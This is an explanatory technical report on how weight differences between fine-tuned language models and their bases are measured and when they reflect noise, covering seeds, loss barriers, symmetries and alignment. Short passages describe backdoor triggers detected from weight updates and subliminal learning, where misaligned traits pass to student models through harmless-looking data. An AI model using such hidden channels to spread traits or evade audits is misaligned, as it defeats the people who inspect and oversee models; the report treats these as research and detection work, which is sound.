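# When weight differences between fine-tuned models carry meaning and when they are noise

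## What a weight difference is and what it could tell us

A weight difference is a neural network's weights after further training minus its weights before. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, so the difference shows how much the further training changed each one. Researchers examine weight differences to find out what a model has learned, compare them to see whether two training methods do the same thing, and add or subtract them to change how a model behaves. Whether these uses are justified depends on the case. Two training runs that differ only in the order of their examples end at different weights, so part of a weight difference usually comes from chance in the training run.

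### Weights, training and seeds

A network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers (its input activations) by a matrix of weights, usually applies a fixed nonlinear function, and passes the result to the next layer. A large language model has billions of weights in hundreds of matrices. Training them requires a loss, a number that is higher when the model's outputs fit the training examples less well. For language models, the loss is usually the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the piece of text that actually came next. The training program takes a small batch of examples, computes which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats with the next batch.

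Developers first train a model on a very large body of general text and then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller, narrower set of examples, such as instructions with good answers. In this report, the base model is the exact checkpoint (saved copy of the weights) from which a fine-tuning run started, even if that checkpoint had already been fine-tuned. For example, Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, fine-tuned the small open model Qwen2.5-0.5B on instructions and then trained the result on pairs of better and worse answers. The base model of that second run is the instruction-tuned model, not the original Qwen.

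A seed is the number that starts a random number generator and so fixes the random choices in a training run. These include the order of the data, the starting values of any newly added weights, and which units dropout switches off during training. Studies differ in what they let the seed change. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a new seed changed all of these but not which examples the model saw. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seed did not affect how the data was shuffled, so all three runs in a group saw the examples in the same order. Altaf's second seeds also came with a new sample of the data. A figure for agreement "between seeds" would mean something different in each study, so every such figure needs a statement of what varied.

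### The difference itself

Write W₀ for one weight matrix of the base model and W₁ for the same matrix after fine-tuning. The weight difference is

ΔW = W₁ − W₀.

If a base layer's weight matrix W₀ has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the fine-tuned matrix W₁ has the rows (3, 2) and (1, 0), then their difference ΔW has the rows (2, 2) and (1, −1). For an input a, the base layer returns W₀a and the fine-tuned layer returns W₁a, so the outputs differ by ΔW·a. When a = (1, 1), the base layer returns (1, 1), the fine-tuned layer returns (5, 1), and ΔW·a is (4, 0).

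This holds for one layer with a fixed input. In a whole network, fine-tuning changes the earlier layers too, so the layer receives a different input a′, and its output changes by ΔW·a′ + W₀(a′ − a). The second term depends on all the earlier layers. A single ΔW therefore specifies exactly how one matrix changed, but is only indirect evidence of how the model's behavior changed.

The same subtraction works on all the weights at once. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) writes all the weights as one vector θ and defines the task vector τ as the fine-tuned θ minus the pretrained θ. An edited model has the weights θ + λτ. Starting from the pretrained model, λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned model, λ = 0.5 stops halfway, and a negative λ moves away from what the fine-tuning taught.

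In full fine-tuning every weight may move. A cheaper method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. It leaves W₀ frozen and trains two thin matrices, B with r columns and A with r rows, whose product supplies the change:

ΔW = (α/r)·BA.

The rank r is small, often between 1 and 64, and α is a constant that the trainer sets. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix with r = 8, training adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million, but ΔW can respond to at most r independent directions of its input. A starts at random values that depend on the seed, and B starts at zero, so ΔW also starts at zero.

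Two LoRA adapters can make the identical change to a model and still have quite different matrices A and B, so anyone comparing LoRA runs has to multiply out the product BA first. For example, doubling B and halving A leaves the product unchanged. More generally, as *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (2025) points out, BA = (BR)(R⁻¹A) for any invertible matrix R.

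### Why people subtract weights

One reason to study weight differences is auditing. Companies and individuals release the weights of fine-tuned models far more readily than the data, and Goel, Kim and colleagues note in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) that even available data are often too large to inspect. In those cases, the weights are the best record of the training. Zhong and Raghunathan, in *Watch the Weights* (2025), used only the strongest directions of ΔW to flag 93 to 100 percent of the uses of backdoors (secret triggers that switch off a model's safety training), while falsely flagging under 1 percent of harmless inputs.

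Researchers can also use weight differences to compare training methods that perform similarly on benchmarks. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained one model with six different losses on the same pool of worked mathematics solutions, and found that three of the losses moved the weights in almost the same direction.

Weight differences can also be used to edit a model. Ilharco and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic comments, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original weights. This cut the share of toxic text in the model's output from 4.8 to 0.8 percent.

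### Four tools for measuring differences

The size of a matrix is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the ΔW above this is √(4 + 4 + 1 + 1) = √10, or about 3.16. The base matrix has norm √2, so the toy update is more than twice as large as the weights it changes. Real updates are mostly much smaller. In the seven pairs of released base and instruction-tuned models that Altaf measured, the update was 1 to 13 percent as large as the weights.

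The cosine compares the directions of two differences and ignores their sizes. It is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two matrices, divided by the product of their norms. Suppose a second run gives ΔW′ with the rows (2, 2) and (−1, 1). The sum of products is 4 + 4 − 1 − 1 = 6, both norms are √10, and the cosine is 0.6. A value of 1 means the two differences have the same direction, −1 means they have opposite directions, and 0 means they are perpendicular. When the two runs differ only in their seed, this number is the between-seed cosine. The value expected by chance depends on the number of entries. Two random matrices with four entries often reach 0.5, but with a million entries the cosine is typically about 0.001 in size, so a cosine of 0.05 between two updates with that many entries is small but far above chance.

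Singular value decomposition takes a matrix apart into simple pieces. It writes

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where each v is an input direction, each u is the output direction to which ΔW sends it, and the singular value σ is the strength of that link, with the strongest first. In the example, ΔW sends the input (1, 1) to (4, 0) and the input (1, −1) to (0, 2). Both inputs have length √2, so the singular values are 4/√2 ≈ 2.83 and 2/√2 ≈ 1.41. Their squares, 8 and 2, add up to 10, the squared Frobenius norm, and the first direction holds 80 percent of that total. The stable rank, the total divided by the largest square, is 10/8 = 1.25, near the minimum of 1, because one direction dominates. The decomposition also explains the cosine of 0.6. The second run has the same strong direction as the first and the opposite weak one, and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

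Subspace overlap measures how much two updates use the same set of directions. It equals ‖UᵀU′‖² / k, where the norm is the Frobenius norm and the columns of U and U′ are the k strongest output directions of each update. The overlap is 1 when the two sets span the same space and 0 when they are perpendicular. In two dimensions with k = 1, it is the squared cosine of the angle between two lines, so (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) overlap by 0.36. Random k-dimensional subspaces of an m-dimensional space overlap by k/m on average, which is one half in this example, so 0.36 is below chance. With k = 16 in the matrices of real models, Altaf puts the chance level at 0.02 to 0.04. Hu and colleagues used a version of this measure to see which directions two LoRA runs with different seeds had in common, and compared the runs with two random matrices, which shared none.

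The overlap does not depend on the sign or strength of an update. An update and its exact negative overlap completely, although their cosine is −1 and one undoes the other.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Subtraction compares the weight in, say, row 5, column 7 of one model with the weight in the same position in the other. This makes sense only if that position has the same role in both models, which it may not. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) notes that reordering GPT-2's attention heads (parallel units within a layer), together with the weights applied to their outputs, gives a model with identical predictions but weights far from the original's.

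A network with two hidden units shows how misleading the difference can be when units are reordered. Its first layer has the rows (3, 0) and (0, 1). Swapping the two units, along with their outgoing weights, gives a first layer with the rows (0, 1) and (3, 0), so the difference has the rows (−3, 1) and (3, −1). This difference is larger than the original matrix and has only one nonzero singular value, so its stable rank is exactly 1. Its spectrum (its list of singular values) looks like that of a strong, focused update, even though the swap involved no training and the network computes the same function as before.

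Fine-tuned models normally share coordinates with their base because they started from it, but this assumption can fail if someone picks the wrong base checkpoint. Altaf compared the released instruction-tuned checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B, an open model, with the main release of its base model and found a cosine of 0.00 between the two sets of weights. The instruction-tuned model had actually been fine-tuned from a checkpoint in a side branch of the repository. The mistake was not apparent from the spectrum of the difference. As a fraction of its maximum, the stable rank was 0.077 for the false difference, compared with 0.080 for the true update and 0.336 for random matrices.

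A single training run cannot show whether a weight difference would recur if the training were repeated. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation in scores between training runs was about twice the sampling error of the benchmark. Weights can vary more than scores do. In the experiment of Nikolich and colleagues, ordinary training on all solutions and training on only the correct ones gave updates with a cosine of 0.996 when both runs had the same seed. Training with the same loss but two different seeds gave cosines between 0.07 and 0.36, depending on the learning rate (the size of the training steps). The two methods therefore give nearly identical updates for a given seed, but part of that similarity comes from the random starting point they shared.

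Two comparisons are needed to tell whether a weight difference is larger, or more structured, than noise and ordinary fine-tuning would make it. A noise baseline is the value a measure takes on a random matrix of the same shape and, where it matters, the same size. A matched control is a run identical to the one under study except that the content of interest is absent. An update can differ from noise without differing from its matched control. The update in Altaf's instruction-tuned Qwen had a stable rank of 0.097, compared with 0.436 for noise, but fine-tuning on Wikipedia gave 0.093 and fine-tuning on program code gave 0.094. Stable rank clearly shows that the update came from fine-tuning, but not that it came from fine-tuning on instructions.

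To test whether a weight difference causes the behaviour attributed to it, one has to add or remove all or part of the difference and see whether the behaviour appears or disappears with it. A change in behaviour is not enough by itself, since damaging the model also changes its behaviour. When Altaf added to the base version of Qwen3-0.6B a random update of the same size as its real one, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 59.5 percent to between 4 and 6 percent. Ilharco and colleagues strengthened their toxicity result by including a random vector of the same size as a control. It left the share of toxic text at 4.8 percent, so the direction of the task vector mattered and not just its length.

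### What counts as noise

"Noise" here means variation that is irrelevant to the question being asked, even if the network depends on it. Consider a network with one input x, two weights a and b, and output b·a·x. Both weights start near zero, and fine-tuning has to make the network return its input unchanged. One run may end with a = b = 1, while different early examples may lead another to a = b = −1. Both solve the task perfectly. Over many runs, the weight differences average out to about zero, so there is no repeatable component, which is the part that survives averaging over seeds. All of the weight difference is specific to the seed, yet removing it from either network destroys what that network learned.

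Something similar happens in large models. In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters from 15 seeds to predict brain scans of people watching films. The weight differences from two seeds had an average cosine of 0.026, but their effects on the predictions correlated at 0.934. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) studied models that match images with text. The cosines between the weight differences from pairs of seeds were 0.14 to 0.24, while descriptors of how training changed the matching agreed at 0.93 to 0.97.

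For a researcher who wants to know what the models learned from the brain-scan data, most of the direction of any one of those 15 updates is noise, because another seed would have produced a different direction without making the model worse. But for someone running one of the 15 models, that model's update makes it work. Ying and colleagues found that the small part of each model's predictions specific to its seed had a correlation of −0.003 with the measured brain activity, so that part is noise for prediction too.

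## When fine-tuned models lie in the same region of low loss

Averaging two models, or adding half a task vector to a base model, relies on the weights in between working too. They don't always work. In the small network b·a·x, averaging the solutions a = b = 1 and a = b = −1 gives a = b = 0, and the output is then always zero. The usual test is to measure the loss along a path from one model to the other.

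### The loss barrier

The straight path between two models with weights θ₁ and θ₂ consists of the mixtures θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂, with λ running from 0 to 1. The loss barrier is the largest rise of the loss L above the level interpolated from the endpoints:

barrier = max over λ of { L(θ(λ)) − [(1 − λ)L(θ₁) + λL(θ₂)] }.

With the single input x = 1, the small network has squared error L = (1 − ab)². On the path from a = b = 1 to a = b = −1, both weights equal 1 − 2λ. The loss is 0 at both ends, 0.56 a quarter of the way along and 1 at the midpoint, so the barrier is 1. A "mode" here is a trained network with low loss, and two models are linearly mode connected when the barrier on the straight path between them is close to zero.

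Some studies subtract the plain average of the two endpoints instead. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) do this with error rates instead of losses, and count anything under 2 percentage points as no barrier. The two versions agree when the endpoints have the same loss. But if the loss climbs evenly from 0.40 at one end to 0.60 at the other, the formula above gives 0, while subtracting the average gives 0.10 even though the path has no hump.

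A curved path between two networks can often avoid a barrier of high loss that lies on the straight line between them. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, report that two groups showed this in 2018 for separately trained image classifiers. Garipov and colleagues joined the networks with simple curves, such as a chain of straight segments. Draxler and colleagues started with the straight line and bent it towards low loss by adjusting points along it.

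Spare hidden units make such detours possible. With one hidden unit, every path from a = b = 1 to a = b = −1 has to pass through a = 0, where the loss is 1. A second hidden unit changes the output to (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x. Now a₂b₂ can grow from 0 to 1 while the first unit's weights shrink to 0, keeping the sum at 1. The first unit's weights can then move from 0 to −1 while a₂b₂ shrinks back to 0, again keeping the sum at 1. The loss is zero along this whole path, although the barrier on the straight line is still 1.

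Yao and colleagues extended work on curved paths to an image generator and a model that matches images with text. Their method moves some layers of one network slightly towards the other, retrains until the loss is low again, and repeats, though several layers stopped short of their target. A curved path is weak evidence about a weight difference because researchers can find one between most pairs of trained networks, even those that share only their architecture and training data. Scaling a task vector or averaging two models also moves the weights along a straight line rather than a curved path.

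### When training settles on a region

Frankle and colleagues asked how early in training the final region becomes fixed. Their method, instability analysis, has four steps:

1. Train a network from random weights for k steps.
2. Make two copies of it.
3. Train both copies to the end, giving each a different data order and different random alterations of the images.
4. Measure the error at 30 evenly spaced points on the straight line between the finished copies.

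They repeated this for many values of k, averaging over nine combinations of starting weights and training runs. At k = 0, where the copies share only their random starting weights, the barrier was negligible for just one network, a small one called LeNet that reads handwritten digits. For all the others, the error between the copies rose to that of random guessing. The barrier then disappeared early in training:

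| Network | Images | Copies connected from | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | handwritten digits (MNIST) | the start | 0% |
| VGG-16 | small photographs (CIFAR-10) | step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | small photographs (CIFAR-10) | step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | large photographs (ImageNet) | epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | large photographs (ImageNet) | epoch 18 | 20% |

(An epoch is one pass through the training data.) Copies that split later also have less time to drift apart, which alone could explain the trend. To test this, Frankle and colleagues gave the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 a full-length training schedule after every split, and the barriers were indistinguishable from before.

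The experiment is now a standard tool. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls it a forked-run experiment. In a newer version, *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) measured both the loss and its curvature along the line. For copies that split late, the curvature varied by a larger factor than the loss did. Models joined by a line of roughly constant loss can therefore still differ in how well they tolerate further small changes to their weights.

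### Starting from one pretrained checkpoint

Fine-tuning runs split after pretraining, much later than these copies, but they then train on new data. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) tested whether the connection still holds. They fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet twice on each of several tasks, including chest X-rays, photographs of objects, clip art and quick sketches. They also trained pairs of networks from random weights on the same tasks.

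The fine-tuned pairs had no barrier between them, and some mixtures of their weights did slightly better than either model. The pairs trained from random weights had clear barriers, even when both networks started from the same random weights. The fine-tuned models were also closer together in weight space. On the photographs, two fine-tuned models were 193 apart, compared with 815 for two networks trained from scratch. On X-rays, the distances were 200 and 255, a much smaller difference, so distance depends on the task as well as on the starting weights.

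These results and those of Frankle and colleagues come from image classifiers that are small by today's standards. For large language models, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a shared pretrained checkpoint as the most important condition for linear connectivity. Its argument is that fine-tuning makes small changes to the weights, and that a bound on a merged model's loss is tighter when the models are close together. This generalisation is plausible, but it is not a measurement of barriers across today's models and fine-tuning methods.

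Separately trained language models have loss barriers between them, which researchers can reduce by using weight symmetries to align the models. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) does this with a broad class of symmetries, and *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) applies the approach to larger models.

### Text classifiers that split into groups

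Fine-tuning models from the same checkpoint does not guarantee that they end up in the same region of low loss. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started from the same checkpoint and differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the training data and the starting weights of the new output layer.

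The copies fell into two groups, with low loss barriers within each group and high ones between them. The groups were almost equally accurate on ordinary test sentences, at 84.4 and 83.9 percent. Juneja and colleagues also tested them on pairs of sentences with the same words but different meanings, such as "the lawyer thanked the judge" and "the judge thanked the lawyer". When the second sentence did not follow from the first, as in this example, the larger group was right 30 percent of the time and the smaller group, of 12 models, was right 10 percent of the time. The smaller group behaved as though word order hardly mattered, while the larger group was more sensitive to grammar.

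Longer training is unlikely to bring such groups together. In a second task, recognising duplicate questions, models near the boundary sometimes drifted to the larger group, but those deep inside either group moved further in. The split also did not appear to come from reordered units, because an alignment program found no reordering that improved the match.

It is less clear how common such splits are. In a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, one of the 48 models accounted for all the substantial barriers. Copies of RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but longer pretraining, had barriers of similar size without forming clear groups. Training the new output layer alone before fine-tuning the rest greatly reduced the barriers between BERT models, which suggests that the random output layer helps push runs apart at the beginning. It is also uncertain how much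 measuring barriers adds to simply measuring the distance between models, which also separated the groups very well.

A barrier may still be a useful warning that two models solve a task differently. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a stronger version of this idea, a conjecture by Lubana and colleagues (2023) that two models must be mechanistically dissimilar if no reordering of units can remove the barrier between them. They called two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave their outputs unaffected. Even if the conjecture is true, two models without a barrier could still work differently.

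Averaging weight differences over seeds can mix two strategies. If 88 runs learn one strategy and 12 learn another, the average difference may not match either.

### The effect of the optimizer

The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, can also affect which solutions connect. AdamW, which has long been the standard choice for language models, scales each weight's step based on the recent size of that weight's gradients. The newer Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole and makes the singular values of its update nearly equal. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the solutions these two optimizers reach.

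Their theory concerns two-layer networks that fit the training data exactly. Earlier work had shown that AdamW, when it converges, limits the largest weight, whereas Muon limits the largest singular value. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for each limit, the zero-loss solutions satisfying it form one connected set if the network is wide enough. For Muon, a width of four times the number of on-off patterns that a hidden unit can produce across the training examples is enough, but that number can be enormous for real data. The AdamW and Muon sets may overlap or be separate, depending on how strong the limits are. The separation can be worse in narrow networks. In an example with two hidden units, every path from the AdamW solutions to the Muon solutions, straight or curved, reaches a loss of at least 0.5.

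Their experiments used versions of GPT-2 with 30 to 50 million weights, trained from scratch on five text collections. After alignment, the straight path between two models had a loss barrier of 0.26 to 0.45 when both were trained with AdamW, and 0.18 to 0.43 when both were trained with Muon. A loss rise of 0.45 means that the typical probability a model gives to the correct next piece of text falls by about 36 percent. When the path could bend once, at a point found by training, all the barriers fell to 0.06 or less. A bent path also joined an AdamW model to a Muon model, with the loss staying between 3.48 and 3.55 while the stable rank of the weights rose steadily from 61 to 140.

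Two models can therefore have almost equal loss but very different spectra, and models of every kind in between also work. But these networks did not share a pretrained checkpoint, so the experiments don't show whether AdamW and Muon would separate two fine-tuning runs that start from the same base.

### Subliminal learning and the shared starting point

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, is a different kind of evidence that the starting point matters. A teacher model with some trait, such as a love of cats, writes sequences of numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains anything else, then fine-tune a student model on the numbers. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with open models. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, they describe students that afterwards name the cat as their favourite animal, although no animal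 appears in their training data.

Cloud and colleagues also built a miniature version using handwritten digits, and *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses it. The teacher and student start from identical weights, and both have extra outputs that play no part in the teacher's training. The student learns to copy only those extra outputs, on images of pure noise, yet it becomes better at recognising digits.

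A theorem by Cloud and colleagues explains how this is possible. Suppose both models start at weights θ₀ and training moves the teacher to θ₀ + τ. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, taken at θ₀ on the student's training inputs. If τ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jτ. One gradient step on half the squared difference, with step size η, changes the student's weights by

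Δθ = ηJᵀJτ, and so τ·Δθ = η‖Jτ‖² ≥ 0.

The student's step never points away from the teacher's weight difference τ, whatever inputs the student trains on. It has a positive component along τ unless the teacher's training left the outputs on those inputs unchanged, though that component may be modest. For example, if the only output is w₁ + 2w₂ and the teacher moved by τ = (0.1, 0), the student moves in the direction (1, 2), which has a cosine of 0.45 with τ.

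The argument assumes that the teacher and student start from the same weights, that the teacher changes only slightly, and that the student takes a single small step while directly imitating the teacher's outputs. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) stresses that the argument guarantees nothing about the later steps of a long training run. A larger change in the teacher strengthens the initial signal but can reduce the share of the change the student recovers.

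The guarantee does not hold when the student has a different base model. The gap between the two models' outputs then reflects all the differences between their bases, and the student's derivatives come from weights unrelated to the teacher's. If the architectures differ, τ·Δθ is undefined. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports experimental evidence that a trait can pass between teacher and student only if they have the same weight initialisation. It likens the teacher to a random network that turns a preference into arbitrary shifts in the numbers, which only a student with the same internal structure can turn back into the preference.

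The theorem does not fully account for the results with language models. In Nief and colleagues' version, the teacher gets its trait from a prompt, so its weights never change and τ is zero. The effect also depends heavily on the training method. Before training, 8.9 percent of a Qwen model's answers about its favourite animal mentioned wolves. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, this rose to 50.4 percent with LoRA adapters of rank 32, but only to 22.0 percent with rank 256, and full fine-tuning removed the effect. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found no transfer with full fine-tuning in three models, and none with plain gradient descent, the rule used in the theorem, even when the training loss was comparably low. A shared starting point therefore seems necessary for this kind of transfer but far from sufficient.

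Harmful traits can spread in the same way. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned teachers to give bad advice and then trained students on harmless prompts. The students became misaligned even when they wrote all the training text themselves and the teacher only supplied probabilities for the words. Every student started from the same original model as its teacher, so the experiment does not test how much the shared start mattered.

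### What a missing barrier justifies

If two models have no barrier between them, any mixture on the line between them has a loss no higher than the corresponding weighted average of their losses. This is enough to justify averaging or interpolating the pair. Averaging three models needs a further test, because Juneja and colleagues found that the loss can rise more in the middle of the triangle between three models than along any of its sides.

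A flat loss along the line between two fine-tuned models doesn't guarantee that adding or subtracting task vectors will keep the loss low, because both edits leave that line. The midpoint between θ₀ + τ₁ and θ₀ + τ₂ is θ₀ + (τ₁ + τ₂)/2. Adding both task vectors at full strength gives θ₀ + τ₁ + τ₂, which is twice as far from the base as the midpoint. Subtracting a task vector gives a model such as θ₀ − τ₁, on the other side of the base.

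Loss can also stay flat along the line between two models because the network tolerates almost any change of that size. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, tested this with very wide image classifiers that they had trained separately and then aligned. Moving one model in a random direction by the full distance to its partner hardly changed its accuracy. Moving it a tenth of the way towards the partner raised accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average, while an equal step in a random direction gave no gain. Language models can be much less tolerant. Altaf's random update to Qwen3-0.6B, for example, destroyed most of the model's mathematical ability. A flat path is therefore more informative when random changes of the same length harm the model.

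Connectivity also doesn't make two weight differences similar. Suppose the loss depends only on the first of three weights and is zero when that weight equals 1. From a base at (0, 0, 0), one run ends at (1, 5, 0) and another at (1, 0, 5). Every point on the line between them has zero loss, yet the cosine between the two weight differences is 1/26, or about 0.04. The distances that Neyshabur and colleagues report for photographs suggest a milder case in real networks. Their fine-tuned models lay about 165 from the checkpoint and 193 from each other. If both runs moved equally far, the cosine between their weight differences was about 0.3, although the path between them had no barrier. Weight differences from LoRA runs can be even closer to perpendicular, as with the brain-scan adapters of Ying and colleagues, where one seed's adapter worked almost as well with another seed's output layer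 as with its own.

Whether a path between two models has a barrier depends on the loss and the examples used to measure it. When Frankle and colleagues measured Inception-v3's errors on test images, it became stable at epoch 28, but on the training images a barrier remained at every split point they tried. Between the two groups of BERT models, the loss on ordinary sentences had a barrier along the straight path, while the loss on the misleading sentence pairs had none. On a curved path that kept the ordinary loss nearly constant, the loss on the misleading pairs rose. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2, the bent path from an AdamW model to a Muon model had a small barrier on the text collection used for training, but on a different collection the loss along it dipped below the level interpolated between the two models' losses.

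## Symmetries of weights and how separately trained models are aligned

Two separately trained networks can have a high loss barrier between them partly because they store similar hidden units in different positions. Hidden units have no natural order, so the fifth unit of one network may compute something unrelated to the fifth unit of the other. Weight alignment rearranges one network's units to match the other's without changing the function the network computes.

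### Swapping two units

The two-unit network from the earlier example has first-layer rows (3, 0) and (0, 1). Here its output weights are 1 and 2, and each unit applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. For the input (1, 1), the units return 3 and 1, and the output is 1·3 + 2·1 = 5. After the swap, the units return 1 and 3, the output weights are 2 and 1, and the output is 2·1 + 1·3 = 5. The swapped network adds the same terms in a different order, so its output matches the original network's for every input.

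With the output weights included, the weight difference has a norm of √22, or about 4.7, while the network's own weights have a norm of √15, or about 3.9. The two versions compute the same function, but averaging their weights produces a different one. Both units end up with incoming weights (1.5, 0.5) and output weight 1.5, so the averaged network returns 6 instead of 5 for the input (1, 1), and 0 instead of 2 for the input (−1, 1).

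A layer with n hidden units has n! possible orders. For 512 units, that number has more than 1,100 digits.

### The symmetries of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector of numbers for each token (a piece of text), called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds its own result to it. Attention layers move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers process each token separately. Li and Shen, in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, set out a broad family of weight changes that leave a transformer's function unchanged:

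| Part of the network | Change to the weights | Why the function stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layer, W₂φ(W₁x + b) | W₁ → PW₁, b → Pb, W₂ → W₂Pᵀ | P reorders the hidden units and Pᵀ undoes it |
| Gated feed-forward layer, W_down[φ(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)] | W_up → SW_up, W_down → W_down S⁻¹ | S multiplies each unit by a nonzero number and S⁻¹ divides by it |
| Attention heads | Reorder the heads, each with all four of its matrices | The layer adds up the heads' outputs |
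| Queries and keys of one head | W_Q → MW_Q, W_K → (M⁻¹)ᵀW_K | The product W_QᵀW_K is the same |
| Values and outputs of one head | W_V → NW_V, W_O → W_O N⁻¹ | The product W_O W_V is the same |
| Residual stream | W → WRᵀ where a layer reads, W → RW where it writes | R rotates the stream and Rᵀ rotates it back |

Here φ is the layer's fixed nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. In a plain feed-forward layer, a unit can be rescaled without changing the layer's output only if φ is a function like ReLU, where doubling the input doubles the output. The smoother GELU function allows only reordering the units.

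In an attention head, W_Q turns one token's vector into a query and W_K turns the other tokens' vectors into keys. The dot product of a query and a key determines how much the query's token draws on the key's token. W_V selects the information to pass on, and W_O writes it to the residual stream. M and N can be any invertible matrices, the same freedom that LoRA's two factors have.

The weights must be adjusted before the residual stream can be rotated without changing the network's output. Before a layer reads the stream, RMSNorm divides the vector by its root mean square and multiplies each entry by a trained gain. Rotation doesn't affect the division, because it preserves the vector's length, but it does change the effect of the gains, which differ between entries. Multiplying the columns of the next weight matrix by the gains, and then setting the gains to 1, removes this problem and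 gives the same network. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the vector's mean, but it reduces to RMSNorm if the mean is removed from everything the layers write to the stream. After these changes, any rotation works, as long as the whole network uses the same one. Multiplying everything written to the stream by one positive number also has no effect, since RMSNorm divides it out.

Rotary position encodings, which most recent language models use, restrict which matrices M leave the attention scores unchanged. They rotate pairs of entries in each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position, which puts a rotation R_{m−n} between W_Qᵀ and W_K when the tokens are at positions m and n. M cancels only if it commutes with all these rotations. For example, if M doubles the first entry of every query and halves the first entry of every key in a two-dimensional head, the scores stay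 the same without rotary encodings. But if the encoding rotates the query by 90 degrees relative to the key, the first entry of the query is multiplied by the second entry of the key, which was not halved, so the doubling no longer cancels.

Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, proved that M can then only rotate and scale each pair of entries. In a head with 64 dimensions, this leaves 64 free numbers instead of 4,096. The older sinusoidal encodings, which the model adds to its input, do not remove any symmetry. The proof covers a single attention layer and excludes some exceptional weights. Nobody has a complete list of symmetries for a whole deep transformer, so two networks may compute the same function because of symmetries that no alignment method accounts for.

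### Why a fine-tuned model keeps its base's coordinates

A small change to the weights that leaves the function unchanged also leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient has no component in that direction. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2026) uses this argument to explain why models descended from the same checkpoint keep its coordinate system. In the network b·a·x, multiplying a by a number slightly above 1 and dividing b by the same number leaves the output unchanged and moves the weights in the direction (a, −b), which is (0.5, −1) when a = 0.5 and b = 1. If the network is trained to return its input, gradient descent moves these weights in the direction (1, 0.5), which is perpendicular to (0.5, −1).

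The argument is exact only for very small steps and for optimizers that scale the step equally in all directions. AdamW scales each weight's step separately, so its first step in this example would raise a and b by about the same amount, which moves the network slightly along the symmetry direction. The drift seems to be small, since Zhang and Goldstein found extremely strong matches between models even after one of them had been trained with AdamW on trillions more tokens.

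The size of real updates rules out the possibility that fine-tuning reorders units. The gradient argument doesn't rule it out, because reordering is a jump rather than a gradual change. If the rows of a matrix are about equally long and roughly perpendicular, moving every row to a new position gives a difference about 1.41 times as large as the matrix. In the released pairs that Altaf measured, the update was at most 0.13 times as large as the weights. Juneja and colleagues' results for fine-tuned BERT models are consistent with this, since no reordering improved the match between the models. A fine-tuned model's ΔW therefore needs no alignment if the correct base model was subtracted.

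Several things can break the shared coordinates:

- Someone may subtract the wrong checkpoint, as nearly happened with OLMo 2.
- Pruning removes units, which shifts the positions of the remaining ones.
- Upcycling starts a larger model from the weights of a smaller one.
- A new tokenizer can assign the same row of the embedding matrix to a different token.
- Conversion software may absorb the normalisation gains in one checkpoint but not in the other.
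- Someone may reorder or rotate a copied model to hide where it came from.

### Checking descent from the weights

The simplest check is the cosine between the full weight matrices of the two models. If an update is 13 percent as large as the base weights and perpendicular to them, the cosine is 1/√(1 + 0.13²), or about 0.99. For two unrelated matrices of the usual size, it is close to zero. The large matrices give the best evidence. Normalisation gains can be similar even in unrelated models, because they are mostly positive numbers of similar size.

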